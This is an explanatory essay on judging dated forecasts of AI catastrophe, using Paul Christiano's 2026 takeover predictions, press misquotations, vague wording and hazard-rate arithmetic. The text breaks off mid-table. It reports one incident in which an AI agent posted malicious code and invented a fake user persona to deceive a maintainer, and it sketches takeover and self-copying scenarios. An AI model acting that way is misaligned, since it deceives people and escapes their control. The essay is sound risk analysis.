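# Dated predictions of existential threat from AI and how to evaluate them

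## What a dated prediction of AI catastrophe contains

A dated prediction of AI catastrophe is a claim that artificial intelligence will, or may, cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control by a stated time. Researchers, company heads and forecasting panels all make such claims, with deadlines ranging from a few months away to the end of the century. Paul Christiano is an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the AI company OpenAI. He made several such predictions in November 2026. They are a useful example because he stated them with unusual care and much of the press still misreported them.

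### Why some researchers expect a catastrophe at all

Developers train an AI system by rewarding some behaviour over other behaviour, rather than writing its goals into it line by line. Training produces whatever behaviour earned the reward, which may differ from what the developers wanted. Christiano helped invent one of the standard methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Christiano and the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton see this method as a temporary fix, since a system can learn to get a good rating without learning to help.

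The worry grows once a system can plan. Power, resources and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal, so a system trained hard to collect reward might undermine human control, gather resources and hide what it has done. Christiano made this argument in September 2026, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI新董事严厉警告* (2026), a Chinese news report, and added that recent incidents had made it more than theoretical. Field reports that he has described one incident from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent built on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code to the software site GitHub to complete a task, then created a second persona, posing as an ordinary user of the product, to persuade the human maintainer that the code was reasonable. People could still shut that agent down, but the fear is that they could not shut down a later system.

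The other part of the argument is about speed. Christiano's main reason for urgency in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) is that AI may soon do AI research by itself. Automated researchers would then find better training methods, which would produce better automated researchers, and so on. If that loop runs fast, people could have superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks) before anyone knows how to control it.

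Writers use several terms for the bad outcome, and they mean different things. Extinction means that every human dies. Disempowerment means that humans survive but no longer decide what happens to them. In an AI takeover, AI systems pursuing their own goals hold decisive power and humans cannot stop them. A takeover could end in extinction, or in disempowerment with few or no deaths. In the forecasting studies that later sections draw on, a global catastrophe means that more than 10% of the people alive die within five years, which today would be over 800 million people. Such a catastrophe could happen without a takeover, for instance if a group of people used AI to design a pathogen, and humanity might recover from it.

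The broadest term is existential catastrophe, which covers extinction and any permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects or of its control over its future. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) uses a similar threshold, covering AI risk at least comparable to human extinction in moral significance.

### Event, window, probability, condition

A complete prediction has four parts: an event, a window in which it must happen, the forecaster's probability that it will, and a condition. The end of the window is the deadline. The condition is whatever the forecaster assumes about the rest of the world. An invented example is "If no treaty slows AI development, there is a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction by the end of 2050."

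Swap "human extinction" for "a global catastrophe" and the honest number has to rise or stay put, because every extinction within five years is also a global catastrophe and most global catastrophes would leave survivors. Move the deadline to 2100 and the number again can only rise or stay put, since everything that happens by 2050 has also happened by 2100. (How to put forecasts with different windows on one scale is a subject of its own.)

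The condition does its work less visibly. A forecaster who wants an overall probability has to average over the worlds where the condition holds and the worlds where it fails:

P(event) = P(condition) × P(event if condition holds) + P(no condition) × P(event if it fails)

Suppose our forecaster gives a 5% chance of catastrophe without a treaty and 1% with one, and thinks a treaty is as likely as not. The overall figure is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 1% = 3%. Someone who agrees about the technology but thinks a treaty is nearly certain will say about 1%. Their overall figures differ only because they disagree about the chance of a treaty, though a reader who saw just those figures might think they disagreed about AI.

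Identical numbers can also be misleading. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Hinton told the BBC a 10% risk of human extinction seemed "a not unreasonable estimate". He gave no time window. Two months later Christiano also used the figure 10%, but for a takeover within a single year, and people might survive a takeover. A forecaster could hold both views, and someone who counted them as agreement would learn very little about either.

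### Christiano's predictions of November 2026

Christiano gave the 2026 Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto that Hinton hosts, scheduled for three evenings from 9 to 11 November (AI Safety Foundation, *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*). Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes the opening most fully. Christiano began with what he called his most important sentence, that there is a "high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" on Earth in the sense that humans do now. Anyone who wanted to stop them, including the US president, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

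Under that definition, Christiano would count a takeover even if it killed nobody, and would still regard it as the end of human self-determination. He does think it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover, or soon afterwards if humans could no longer keep the environment habitable.

Christiano said the size of the risk was hard to estimate, and he gave a number for only one case. If developers build AI as fast as they can, he said, a takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip". He hopes governments will intervene and lower that figure, but he still called the risk exceptionally high with realistic policy responses. He also saw "meaningful risk" within six to 12 months, though he said much of the three-year risk lies further out. On the second night, he gave the near window as six to 18 months and called the risk "material", according to *AI development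 unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (Nichols, 2026).

In an interview published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on 16 November (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano, speaking as a private citizen, came closer to giving a one-year figure. He estimated "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". He put the risk at "significantly more" than 10% if developers proceed at full speed, without precautions that would slow them much. He also gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year on the current trajectory, if nobody slows down.

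Christiano's older overall estimates, given in September, were a 4% chance that humans catastrophically lose control within a year and a 15% chance within three years (Dellinger, 2026, *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely*). Christiano called both subjective judgments.

| When stated | Event | Window | Probability | Condition | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
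| September | Catastrophic loss of control | 1 year | 4% | None | Dellinger |
| September | Catastrophic loss of control | 3 years | 15% | None | Dellinger |
| 9 November | AI takeover | 3 years | "High" | None | Wells |
| 9 November | AI takeover | 3 years | About 50% | Development as fast as possible | Wells |
| 9 November | AI takeover | 6 to 12 months | "Meaningful" | None | Wells |
| 10 November | AI takeover | 6 to 18 months | "Material" | None | Nichols |
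| 16 November | AI takeover | 1 year | Nearer 10% than 1% | None | Patel |
| 16 November | AI takeover | 1 year | Well above 10% | Full speed, no precautions that slow it much | Patel |
| 16 November | Superintelligence | 1 year | About 1 in 3 | No slowdown | Patel |

Christiano's 15% and 50% figures both cover three years, but the first is an overall figure and the second assumes the fastest possible development. The difference between them therefore need not mean that his estimate tripled in two months. If he held both at once, the averaging formula would cap the chance he gave to full-speed development at 30%, because 30% × 50% is already 15%. That is compatible with his remark, which Dellinger also reports, that companies like OpenAI are not going to build as fast as they can. He may not have held both at once, however. He told his audience that the previous three to six months had been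 extremely alarming, so his overall figure has probably gone up since September.

The one-year figure is also imprecise, because "more like 10% than 1%" gives only an order of magnitude. The halfway point between 1% and 10% on a logarithmic scale is a little over 3%, so even September's 4% would fit the phrase. The phrase therefore doesn't establish a rise from 4% to exactly 10%.

### How the press mixed the numbers

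A headline has room for one or two of the four parts, and reporters chose different ones. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, kept the event and the window but turned the order-of-magnitude estimate into a point estimate, and reported the conditional figures correctly in the article. Field's headline gave the three years but no probability. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) kept all four parts but changed the condition from Christiano's "as fast as possible" to labs failing to take "proactive steps". These conditions differ because a lab can take proactive steps, such as tightening its security or hiring more safety staff, while still building as quickly as it can.

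The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in the opening summary of *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) that pressing ahead at full speed means a 50% chance of disaster. He kept the condition in Christiano's prediction but left out its three-year window. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, changed the event, writing that AI may *try* to take over in the next three years. A failed attempt would make that sentence true but would not fulfill Christiano's prediction.

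Gibbs's headline comes from a separate remark. Christiano told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. He gave no probability and no time frame shorter than a lifetime, and a leading cause of death can account for well under half of all deaths. Wells nonetheless ran a subtitle saying that AI "will probably kill most of us", a much stronger claim than any in the passages Wells quotes.

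The worst misattribution is in Wilkins (2026), *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, which credits Christiano with the words of Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Shlegeris had written that there was a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year AI misalignment would stop people going about life normally, because they were dead or enslaved or because of collateral damage such as a major war. Dellinger had quoted both men in the same article and attributed their words correctly. Wilkins cited that article but ran Shlegeris's sentence as a continuation of Christiano's speech. Wilkins also moved Christiano's coin flip from three years to "the next year or so", and described it as perhaps the best odds available, when Christiano had offered it as the figure for the most reckless path. A day later, 24 Канал's Ukrainian article *Член ради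 директорів OpenAI каже, що вже за рік ми можемо опинитися* (2026) also attributed the 20% to Christiano.

Correct attribution matters because Shlegeris's event is much broader than Christiano's. A war or the release of a bioweapon would count even if humans stayed in charge. Their estimates of 20% and roughly 10%, both for one year, therefore don't necessarily conflict.

### A date for AGI is not a date for catastrophe

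Patel titled the interview "We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government". The title gives a possible date for a capability, but does not predict that AIs will use it. Readers often confuse the two kinds of prediction, especially in forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people do. A forecast that AGI will arrive by 2030 does not itself predict a catastrophe. To predict one, a forecaster must add that the systems will have goals their makers did not intend, that the usual means of correction will fail, and that the systems will then act and win. Each step has its own probability and takes time.

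Christiano's one-year figures show the gap between the arrival of superintelligence and a takeover. With no slowdown, he gives superintelligence about a one in three chance and puts the chance of takeover at "significantly more" than 10%. If a takeover within the year would require superintelligence, its probability cannot exceed one in three. The difference between the two probabilities is then the chance that superintelligence exists by late 2027 and humans are still in charge, at least for the time being. A global catastrophe could also come before AGI, through misuse of a far less capable system.

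### Who could declare the prediction true or false

The three years from the first lecture end on 9 November 2029. If governments still regulate AI companies the next morning, and a court can still get a data centre shut down, any newspaper reader could report that no takeover had happened. It would be harder to judge a forecaster who had given the takeover a 15% or 50% chance. But nobody would be left to confirm an extinction, and the survivors of a takeover might know what had happened and have no way to publish it, or no reason to care who had forecast it.

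People would argue about the cases in between. Christiano's definition depends on what would happen *if* someone tried to stop the systems, and perhaps nobody will have tried. Systems that conceal their activity might hold that kind of power for months before using it. Governments and firms might also come to depend on AI so heavily that switching it off would be physically possible but economically ruinous, and observers would disagree about whether that was a takeover. If a small group of people seized a country with AI systems that obeyed them, the systems would be unstoppable and pursuing goals, but the goals would be human ones. Nichols paraphrases the event as AI having overpowered governments and calling the shots "in a domain" that humans used to control, which might include something much smaller than the whole Earth. None of the statements quoted here names a judge or a test that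 would settle such cases.

The short window, "in the next six to 12 months", could mean any time before November 2027 or only between May and November 2027.

The 50% figure is also conditional. It applies only if developers go as fast as they can, and Christiano himself expects that they will not. By 2029 there will have been some delay, regulation or cancelled training run, and a defender of the figure will be able to point to it and say that the condition was not met. A critic could reply that a six-week pause hardly counts, but nobody specified in advance how much slowing would be enough.

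The superintelligence forecast is easier to check than the rest. Its deadline is about 16 November 2027, and people will very likely be alive then to compare the systems' work with that of the best humans. But Christiano described such systems as "much better than humans at almost everything", and people could disagree a lot about what counts as "almost everything".

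## Why "within decades" is hard to check

Most public warnings about AI are much less specific than Christiano's. A typical one is "AI could pose an existential threat within decades." It is hard to think of an observation, in 2040 or in 2090, that would prove it wrong.

### What the sentence leaves open

A prediction that AI "could" kill everyone within decades is compatible with every outcome. The speaker would be right if it happened in 2045, but wouldn't be wrong if nothing had happened by 2100, having never said that it would. Philip Tetlock is a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania who runs large forecasting tournaments. In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Gardner (2015) complain that a forecaster who uses "could", "might" or "may" could "be saying almost anything".

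Sherman Kent, who supervised intelligence estimates at the CIA, lists "could" as a synonym for "possible" in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), but adds that analysts also used it to report a capability. They might write that the Soviets could develop a certain radar, meaning that the Soviets had the means, even with no evidence that anyone was building one. Similarly, "AI could pose a threat" might mean that AI will have the means to do terrible harm, or that there is some chance it will do it.

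The phrase "pose a threat" also makes the prediction hard to check, because a threat can exist for years without a catastrophe. If AI systems able to overpower governments exist by 2040 but never try to, the speaker can still claim to have been right. Someone who thinks today's systems are already a threat can claim that the prediction has already come true.

"Within decades" sets no deadline, because it could mean two decades or nine. The window also moves forward each time someone repeats the prediction. Someone who says "within 30 years" in 2026 has until 2056, and if they repeat it in 2036, the new prediction runs to 2066. Repeating it needn't be dishonest, since the speaker may see as much danger in the 30 years after 2036 as they had seen in the 30 years after 2026. But the first prediction still comes due in 2056. "Within decades" gives no such date, so a listener can't tell whether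 the speaker has a steady view of the risk or keeps pushing the date back.

### How people read such words

Kent became interested in the problem because of a misunderstanding over a US intelligence estimate of March 1951, which called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Kent what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which shocked the man, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. They had debated and approved the text without noticing that they disagreed about what it meant.

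*The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a companion article by Wark, tested whether this was a fluke. Wark sent a questionnaire to intelligence offices and policy staffs, and 240 analysts and 63 policy officers replied, putting a percentage on each expression in a list. Wark counted an expression as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of the answers fell within ten points of the most common one. "Probably" passed, with 90% of analysts within ten points of the most common answer, 75%. "Could" failed, with 60% of analysts and 56% of policy officers in that range, and "possibly" did worse.

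The most common figure for "could" was 50%, but that doesn't mean people took the word to mean an even chance. When someone marked a range, Wark recorded its midpoint, so an answer of 10% to 90% was recorded as 50%.

Later studies found similar spreads. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* (2025) reports a survey that included 19 professional avalanche forecasters in Scotland. The numbers they assigned to "possible" ranged from 2 to 50 out of 100, and those for "likely" from 8 to 64. So one forecaster's "possible" was well above another's "likely", although both issue the same kind of warning.

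The best-known case of harm from vague wording is the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts how the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the invasion about a 30% chance of working but wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance of success", which he took as encouragement. According to *Vague verbiage in forecasting*, the forecasting firm Good Judgment has since asked workshop participants what "fair chance" means. Their answers ranged from 15% to 75%, with a median of 60%, double the Joint Chiefs' estimate.

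Researchers have studied words for time less, but Wark included two. For "next few years", 19% of respondents chose two to three years, 30% chose two to four, and 34% chose two to five. Hardly anyone refused to answer, so people thought the phrase had a definite meaning but disagreed about what it was. Wark didn't ask about "decades". If readers split over it in the same proportions, some would expect the period to end after 30 years and others after 50, so for 20 years they would disagree about whether the prediction had failed.

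### Making the sentence checkable

Decision analysts, who help people structure choices under uncertainty, have a simple test for whether an event is well defined. The event passes if a clairvoyant who knew every fact about the future, down to the contents of each bank account and computer, could answer yes or no without asking what you meant. Ronald Howard, a founder of the field, calls this the clarity test and reviews it with other working methods in *Decision Analysis* (Howard, 1988). It is also known as the clairvoyance test.

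The example sentence fails the clairvoyant test. A clairvoyant might know that a company switched off a dangerous system in 2047 and still have to ask whether that was a threat, whether it was existential, and whether 2047 counts as "within decades". The word "could" is even harder to check, because a clairvoyant sees what happens but has no special knowledge of what might have happened instead.

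Adding a date doesn't guarantee a pass. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* collects old forecasts, and one from 1964 has both a start and an end: a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Nobody can score it, because wide access might mean thousands of people or billions, and the growing internet reached those numbers in different decades. A forecast from 1972 that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to score. (The level in 2000 was about 370, so it was wrong.)

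Kent's remedy addressed the probability. Estimators should first decide on rough odds and then choose a phrase from a short fixed list, on which "almost certain" meant about 93%, "probable" about 75% and "probably not" about 30%, each with a stated margin. They should use "possible" and its synonyms, including "could", only for things that were neither certain nor impossible and to which they could attach no odds. Under Kent's rules, anyone who uses the specimen sentence is admitting that they have no idea how likely the event is, though few readers would take it that way.

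Tetlock (2015) argues in *Edge Master Class 2015* that people make vague forecasts because vagueness benefits them. He describes prominent pundits as having mastered "appearing to go out on a limb" without doing so. They describe a vivid scenario but leave out the conditions, the time frame and the likelihood, so nobody can measure their accuracy. This is sensible for someone whose reputation would suffer from a clear miss. Forecasting tournaments prevent it by requiring entrants to put explicit probabilities on well-defined outcomes in well-defined periods. The machine-learning researcher Nicholas Carlini sees the same habit on both sides of arguments about AI. *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024) points out that people will say that AIs can never reason, or that AIs will be as smart as PhDs, because nobody can refute either claim.

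An outsider can make someone else's loose forecast checkable only by guessing at details the forecaster could have supplied in a paragraph. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* lists what such systems should be able to do, starting with nearly all of AI research and development, and counts the prediction as clearly false if AI obviously can't do any of it by the start of July 2027. The probability was less clear. "We expect" sounded like more than 50%, while other company statements that used "could" sounded like about 25%. Redwood assumed 50% and invited corrections.

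Here are three rewrites of the specimen sentence, each of which could turn out true or false. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Version | Event | Deadline | Probability | Condition | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | AI causes a global catastrophe (more than 10% of people die within five years) | End of 2055 | 4% | None | UN population figures for the deaths, a named panel for the cause |
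| Control | An AI system keeps running for a year after the US and Chinese governments have both publicly ordered it shut down | End of 2045 | 3% | No treaty limiting AI training is in force before 2035 | Two news agencies named in advance |
| Capability | In a test, an AI system copies itself onto outside computers and survives there for 30 days while a hired security team tries to remove it | End of 2032 | 40% | None | A published report by the UK AI Security Institute |

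The version about deaths is closest to what most people picture, but it leaves out every outcome in which humans survive in large numbers and no longer control anything. Christiano's definition of a takeover would include those. The cause could also be disputed, for example if terrorists used a chatbot to help design a virus, so a panel decides. Open Philanthropy calls this the "human judge" approach, in which forecasters write the forecast down as well as they can and a named person rules on it later. This approach can make almost any vague forecast checkable, but it is often too expensive, and the panel must still be alive to rule.

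The version about control covers a takeover without deaths. It replaces the "if someone tried" in Christiano's definition with an actual attempt, so a takeover that nobody resists would count as a "no". It could also wrongly count as a "yes" a program that hides on stolen servers for a year while people still run the world. The forecast is also conditional, so a treaty in 2031 would void it. Kent complained about estimators who dodged hard requests by saying "only if ... if ... and if" and never estimating the ifs, so this forecaster should also publish a probability for the treaty.

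The version about capability has a deadline near enough to be useful, and it takes "pose a threat" literally. But it doesn't predict a catastrophe, because a system might pass the test in 2029 and never harm anyone. The result also depends on the institute still existing, running the test and publishing what it found. Carlini similarly replaces "as smart as PhDs" with a narrower question that has a clear answer, which is whether an AI system can pass the PhD qualifying exam at Berkeley.

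Two people could both sign the original sentence and seem to agree, even if one gave 40% to all three versions and the other gave 40% to the capability version but almost nothing to the other two.

One result usually can't prove even a well-defined forecast wrong. Wharton's *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* mentions a journalist who called a forecast wrong because it gave a law a 25% chance of surviving and a court upheld the law. But events with a 25% chance happen a quarter of the time. Precise wording lets people agree on what happened, but judging the forecaster takes many forecasts.

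### Does a time limit change what researchers answer?

If people took deadlines seriously, adding one to a question should lower their estimates, or at least not raise them. We can check this using *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. All had recently published at leading AI venues, and about 15% of the people contacted took part.

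In one group, 1,321 respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question had no time limit. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. Another 655 people answered the same question with "within the next 100 years" added. Their median was also 5%, and their mean was 14.4%. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers.

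The researchers assigned people to the questions at random, and nobody saw more than one version, so the comparison between groups is fair. The means differ in the direction logic requires, but the gap is small. Based on the published spreads and group sizes, a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.3 to 3.9 percentage points, so chance alone could have produced it. The identical medians are even weaker evidence, since people tend to pick round numbers like 5%.

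The result has at least two possible explanations. Respondents may have thought about the date and decided that nearly all the danger falls in the next century. That would be reasonable, because the survey's combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. If superhuman AI arrives by mid-century and is going to destroy us, it will probably do so before 2123. Or respondents may have had a general feeling of "small but real risk", written down 5%, and ignored the time limit. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers would have had to ask each person about several deadlines, or give other groups much shorter ones. They asked no extinction question with a limit of 20 or 30 years, so we don't know how respondents would have answered one that said "within decades".

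A third version of the question gives some reason to suspect the less flattering explanation. In this version, 661 people estimated the probability that human *inability to control* future advanced AI would cause extinction or disempowerment. This is only one way AI advances could cause such an outcome, so the estimates should have been no higher than for the general question. They were higher, with a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%, apparently because spelling out a mechanism made the disaster easier to believe in. If narrowing the event can raise the mean by three points, it would be a mistake to read much into a fall of under two points when the time window narrows.

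### The case for staying vague

Some people leave out dates and numbers on purpose, and their reasons deserve an answer.

People who predict an existential threat from AI "within decades" may not know when it will come. The arrival of dangerous AI depends on research nobody has done yet and political decisions nobody has made, so naming 2045 would suggest knowledge they don't have. This is a good argument against giving a single date, but not against giving probabilities for several dates. Without claiming to know the year, a forecaster might give a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2030, 6% by 2040, 10% by 2060 and 12% by 2100 (these figures are invented). "When do you expect it?" can be the wrong question, because this forecaster doesn't think catastrophe is more likely than not by any of these dates, but still thinks the 2030s are about as dangerous as the 2040s and 2050s combined.

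A harder objection is that the numbers themselves are bogus. Kent called the colleagues who made it "the poets", and one of them told him he was giving language a false precision. Friedman and colleagues quote a modern version from a textbook on intelligence analysis: what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance, apart from greater conviction? To test the objection, they took 888,328 forecasts of world events from Tetlock's tournament, rounded them to imitate vaguer language, and measured how much the average squared error grew. It rose by 31% with two categories, roughly "likely" and "unlikely", by 12% with three, and by about 2% with seven equal categories. So the extra detail in people's numbers was mostly real information, although seven well-defined phrases kept nearly all of it for an ordinary forecaster. The best forecasters lost far more accuracy from rounding. "Could" is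 cruder than anything in the test because it puts everything between impossible and certain into one category.

Those forecasts looked ahead 76 days on average, and the people who made them got regular feedback on questions about elections and missile tests. The study therefore can't show that anyone can tell 6% from 10% for an event in 2060, and the survey of AI researchers suggests that long-range estimates are quite unreliable. When Grace and colleagues fixed the probability and asked for the year, respondents put a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task 17 years away. When they fixed the years and asked for the probability, the 50% point was 34 years away. Given that gap, a curve drawn to the nearest percent would be false precision.

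But a forecaster can state how imprecise a prediction is. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, written for European food-safety assessments, allows experts to choose several probability bands if one would overstate what they know. An expert who has no idea may choose all of them, which amounts to "somewhere between 0% and 100%". An AI forecast using this approach might be "between 1% and 20% by 2060". Readers can see that this range is wide, and someone who thinks the risk is one in a million, or 90%, knows that they disagree.

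The last reason is that some warnings aren't meant as forecasts. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement, with no date or probability, saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders signed it, including Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It showed governments that many well-informed people were worried. A spread of probabilities would have been useless for this purpose, because the signatories would never have agreed on one. Without it, someone who feared catastrophe in five years and someone who feared it in 50 could both sign.

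Kestin and Soares show that people who agree with the 2023 sentence can still disagree about how large the risk is. They surveyed people attending a talk by Soares, who argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, so the audience was hardly neutral. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 people in the main analysis agreed with the sentence, but only 57% put the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment at 40% or more, assuming AI companies go largely unimpeded. So at least 36% agreed that the risk should be a global priority but put it below 40%.

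Kent would have accepted a warning like this. When a matter was important and no one could give odds, he thought "possible" was the honest word and should prompt readers to make contingency plans. But he warned that readers go numb if they see it too often. A warning without a number also leaves readers to guess the odds themselves. A National Academies publication describes a survey on the chance that a virus would start to spread efficiently between people within the next three years. Public health experts mostly put the chance at around 10%. Technology experts, who were intelligent outsiders to the subject and had not heard that figure, gave higher ones.

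People who sign a joint statement can also publish their own dates and probabilities. The statement can then attract attention, and governments can use the individual forecasts to decide whether to prepare for 2030 or for 2060. Without those forecasts, a list of several hundred signatures contains no information about timing, and no future event will show whether the signatories were right.

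## How to compare predictions with different time limits

Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe within 30 years, and another gives a 50% chance within three. The second forecaster is more worried, and to see by how much, we can express both forecasts as a risk per year. Medical researchers and engineers do this routinely, using a set of methods called survival analysis.

### From a probability to a yearly rate

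A cumulative probability is the chance that an event has happened by a given date. A hazard rate is the chance per year that it happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. For example, the hazard rate for death at age 100 is the chance that someone who has reached 100 dies within the year. That chance is quite high, even though a newborn is unlikely to die at 100, because most people die sooner.

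*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies this to an irreversible loss of human control over AI. If the hazard is 1% a month, the chance of getting through one month safely is 99%, and the chance of getting through 12 is 0.99¹², or about 89%. The risk over the year is therefore about 11%, slightly less than the sum of the monthly hazards (12%), because an irreversible loss can happen only once.

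If we cut time into ever shorter slices and multiply the chances of surviving each one, we get the general formula:

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du)

Here h is the hazard rate, S(t) is the chance of no catastrophe by time t, and the integral is the total hazard built up so far. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use the same equation for human-caused existential catastrophes of every kind. If the hazard is constant, the formula simplifies to S(t) = exp(−ht), and a forecast of probability p within T years implies

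h = −ln(1 − p) / T

*Cost-Utility Analysis of Venous Thromboembolism Prophylaxis Strategies*, a study of hip and knee replacements in England, uses this conversion to turn two-year risks of complications into one-year risks. Applied to forecasts of catastrophe, it gives these figures:

| Forecast | Probability divided by years | Constant hazard rate, per year | Chance in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
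| 10% in 30 years | 0.33% | 0.35% | 0.35% |
| 15% in 3 years | 5% | 5.4% | 5.3% |
| 50% in 3 years | 17% | 23% | 21% |
| 75% in 18 months | 50% | 92% | 60% |

So the forecaster who says 50% in three years sees about 66 times as much danger per year as the one who says 10% in 30. Dividing the probability by the number of years works well enough for small risks but badly for large ones. The last two columns also differ more as the risk grows, because a hazard is a rate and not a probability, as *Survival Analysis Revisited* (2025) points out. A hazard can exceed 100% a year; for example, a 75% chance within one year is a rate of 139%.

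Small annual risks add up over long periods. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year. *Extinction risk and longtermism* calculates that, at this rate, humanity has just over a 90% chance of surviving a century and less than a one in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years. Catastrophe is eventually certain if the annual risk stays above some fixed level above zero forever, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that long-term survival is possible only if the risk eventually falls towards zero. So anyone who puts the risk of existential catastrophe at 20% "ever" is also predicting that the annual risk will become very low.

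People who confuse cumulative risk with the risk in a single period can badly misjudge how much a safety measure is worth. Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that some philosophers have overvalued efforts to reduce existential risk partly because they focused on cumulative risk when they should have used single-period risk.

### Why the risk from AI is not the same every year

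A constant hazard is a reasonable model for asteroids and supernovas, the examples in *Survivorship curves and existential risk*. It is the only "memoryless" model, in which the chance of disaster next year doesn't depend on how many years have passed. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, compares a constant hazard to radioactive decay, where an atom that has lasted a thousand years is no more likely to decay in the next minute than a new one.

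A constant hazard is a poor model for AI takeover. If only a system that could overpower governments could take over, the risk is zero in any year when no such system exists. For example, if no such system can exist before 2040, the forecast of 10% in 30 years, counted from the start of 2027, implies a hazard of zero for the first 13 years and an average of 0.62% a year for the remaining 17, nearly twice the figure in the table.

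The danger may also grow quickly after it starts. The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes scenarios of AI development, gives a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier* with a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover during a full-speed "takeoff" of 18 months. The takeoff starts when AI can fully automate coding and ends when AI dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) uses these numbers as an illustration and assumes that three quarters of the total hazard falls in about the last three months. On that assumption, the chance of a takeover in the first 15 months is 29%, compared with 69% if the hazard were constant and the 18-month total were still 75%.

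The AI Futures Project also suggests capping each company's existential risk at about 1% a month, which it says is consistent with a total risk of around 40% with three leading companies. Three companies at the cap add up to a risk of 3% a month, which gives a 42% chance of takeover over 18 months. But the cap is meant to slow companies down. If the takeoff then took 30 months, the longest that Gan's scenario allows before a rival catches up, the same cap would permit a 59% chance.

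Some risks don't build up with time. Gan distinguishes "state hazard", the danger of having a certain model in the world, from "step hazard", the danger of training a stronger one. State hazard grows with every month the model is in use. Step hazard depends on how much capability increases, so spreading the same increase over twice as many years would leave it unchanged. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* treats a step risk as a single event that multiplies humanity's chance of survival by a fixed factor. If nobody knows when the event will happen, forecasters spread the risk over all the possible dates. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, therefore keeps estimates of risk per event, such as the risk from one invention, separate from estimates for 10 or 50 years.

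### A forecast in two stages

It is usually clearer to forecast the arrival of dangerous AI and then what happens afterwards. For each possible arrival date a, multiply the chance that dangerous AI arrives then by the chance that it causes a catastrophe in the time left before the deadline T. Then add up the results:

P(catastrophe by T) = Σₐ P(arrival at a) × P(catastrophe within T − a of arrival)

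Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, disagree only about when such AI will arrive. Both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% within three years of its arrival and 20% within ten, with no further danger after that.

| Dangerous AI arrives at the start of | Ana's chance | Ben's chance | Catastrophe by end of 2030, if so | By end of 2050, if so | By end of 2100, if so |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 60% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
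| 2040 | 20% | 25% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 2060 | 10% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 2101 or later, or never | 10% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

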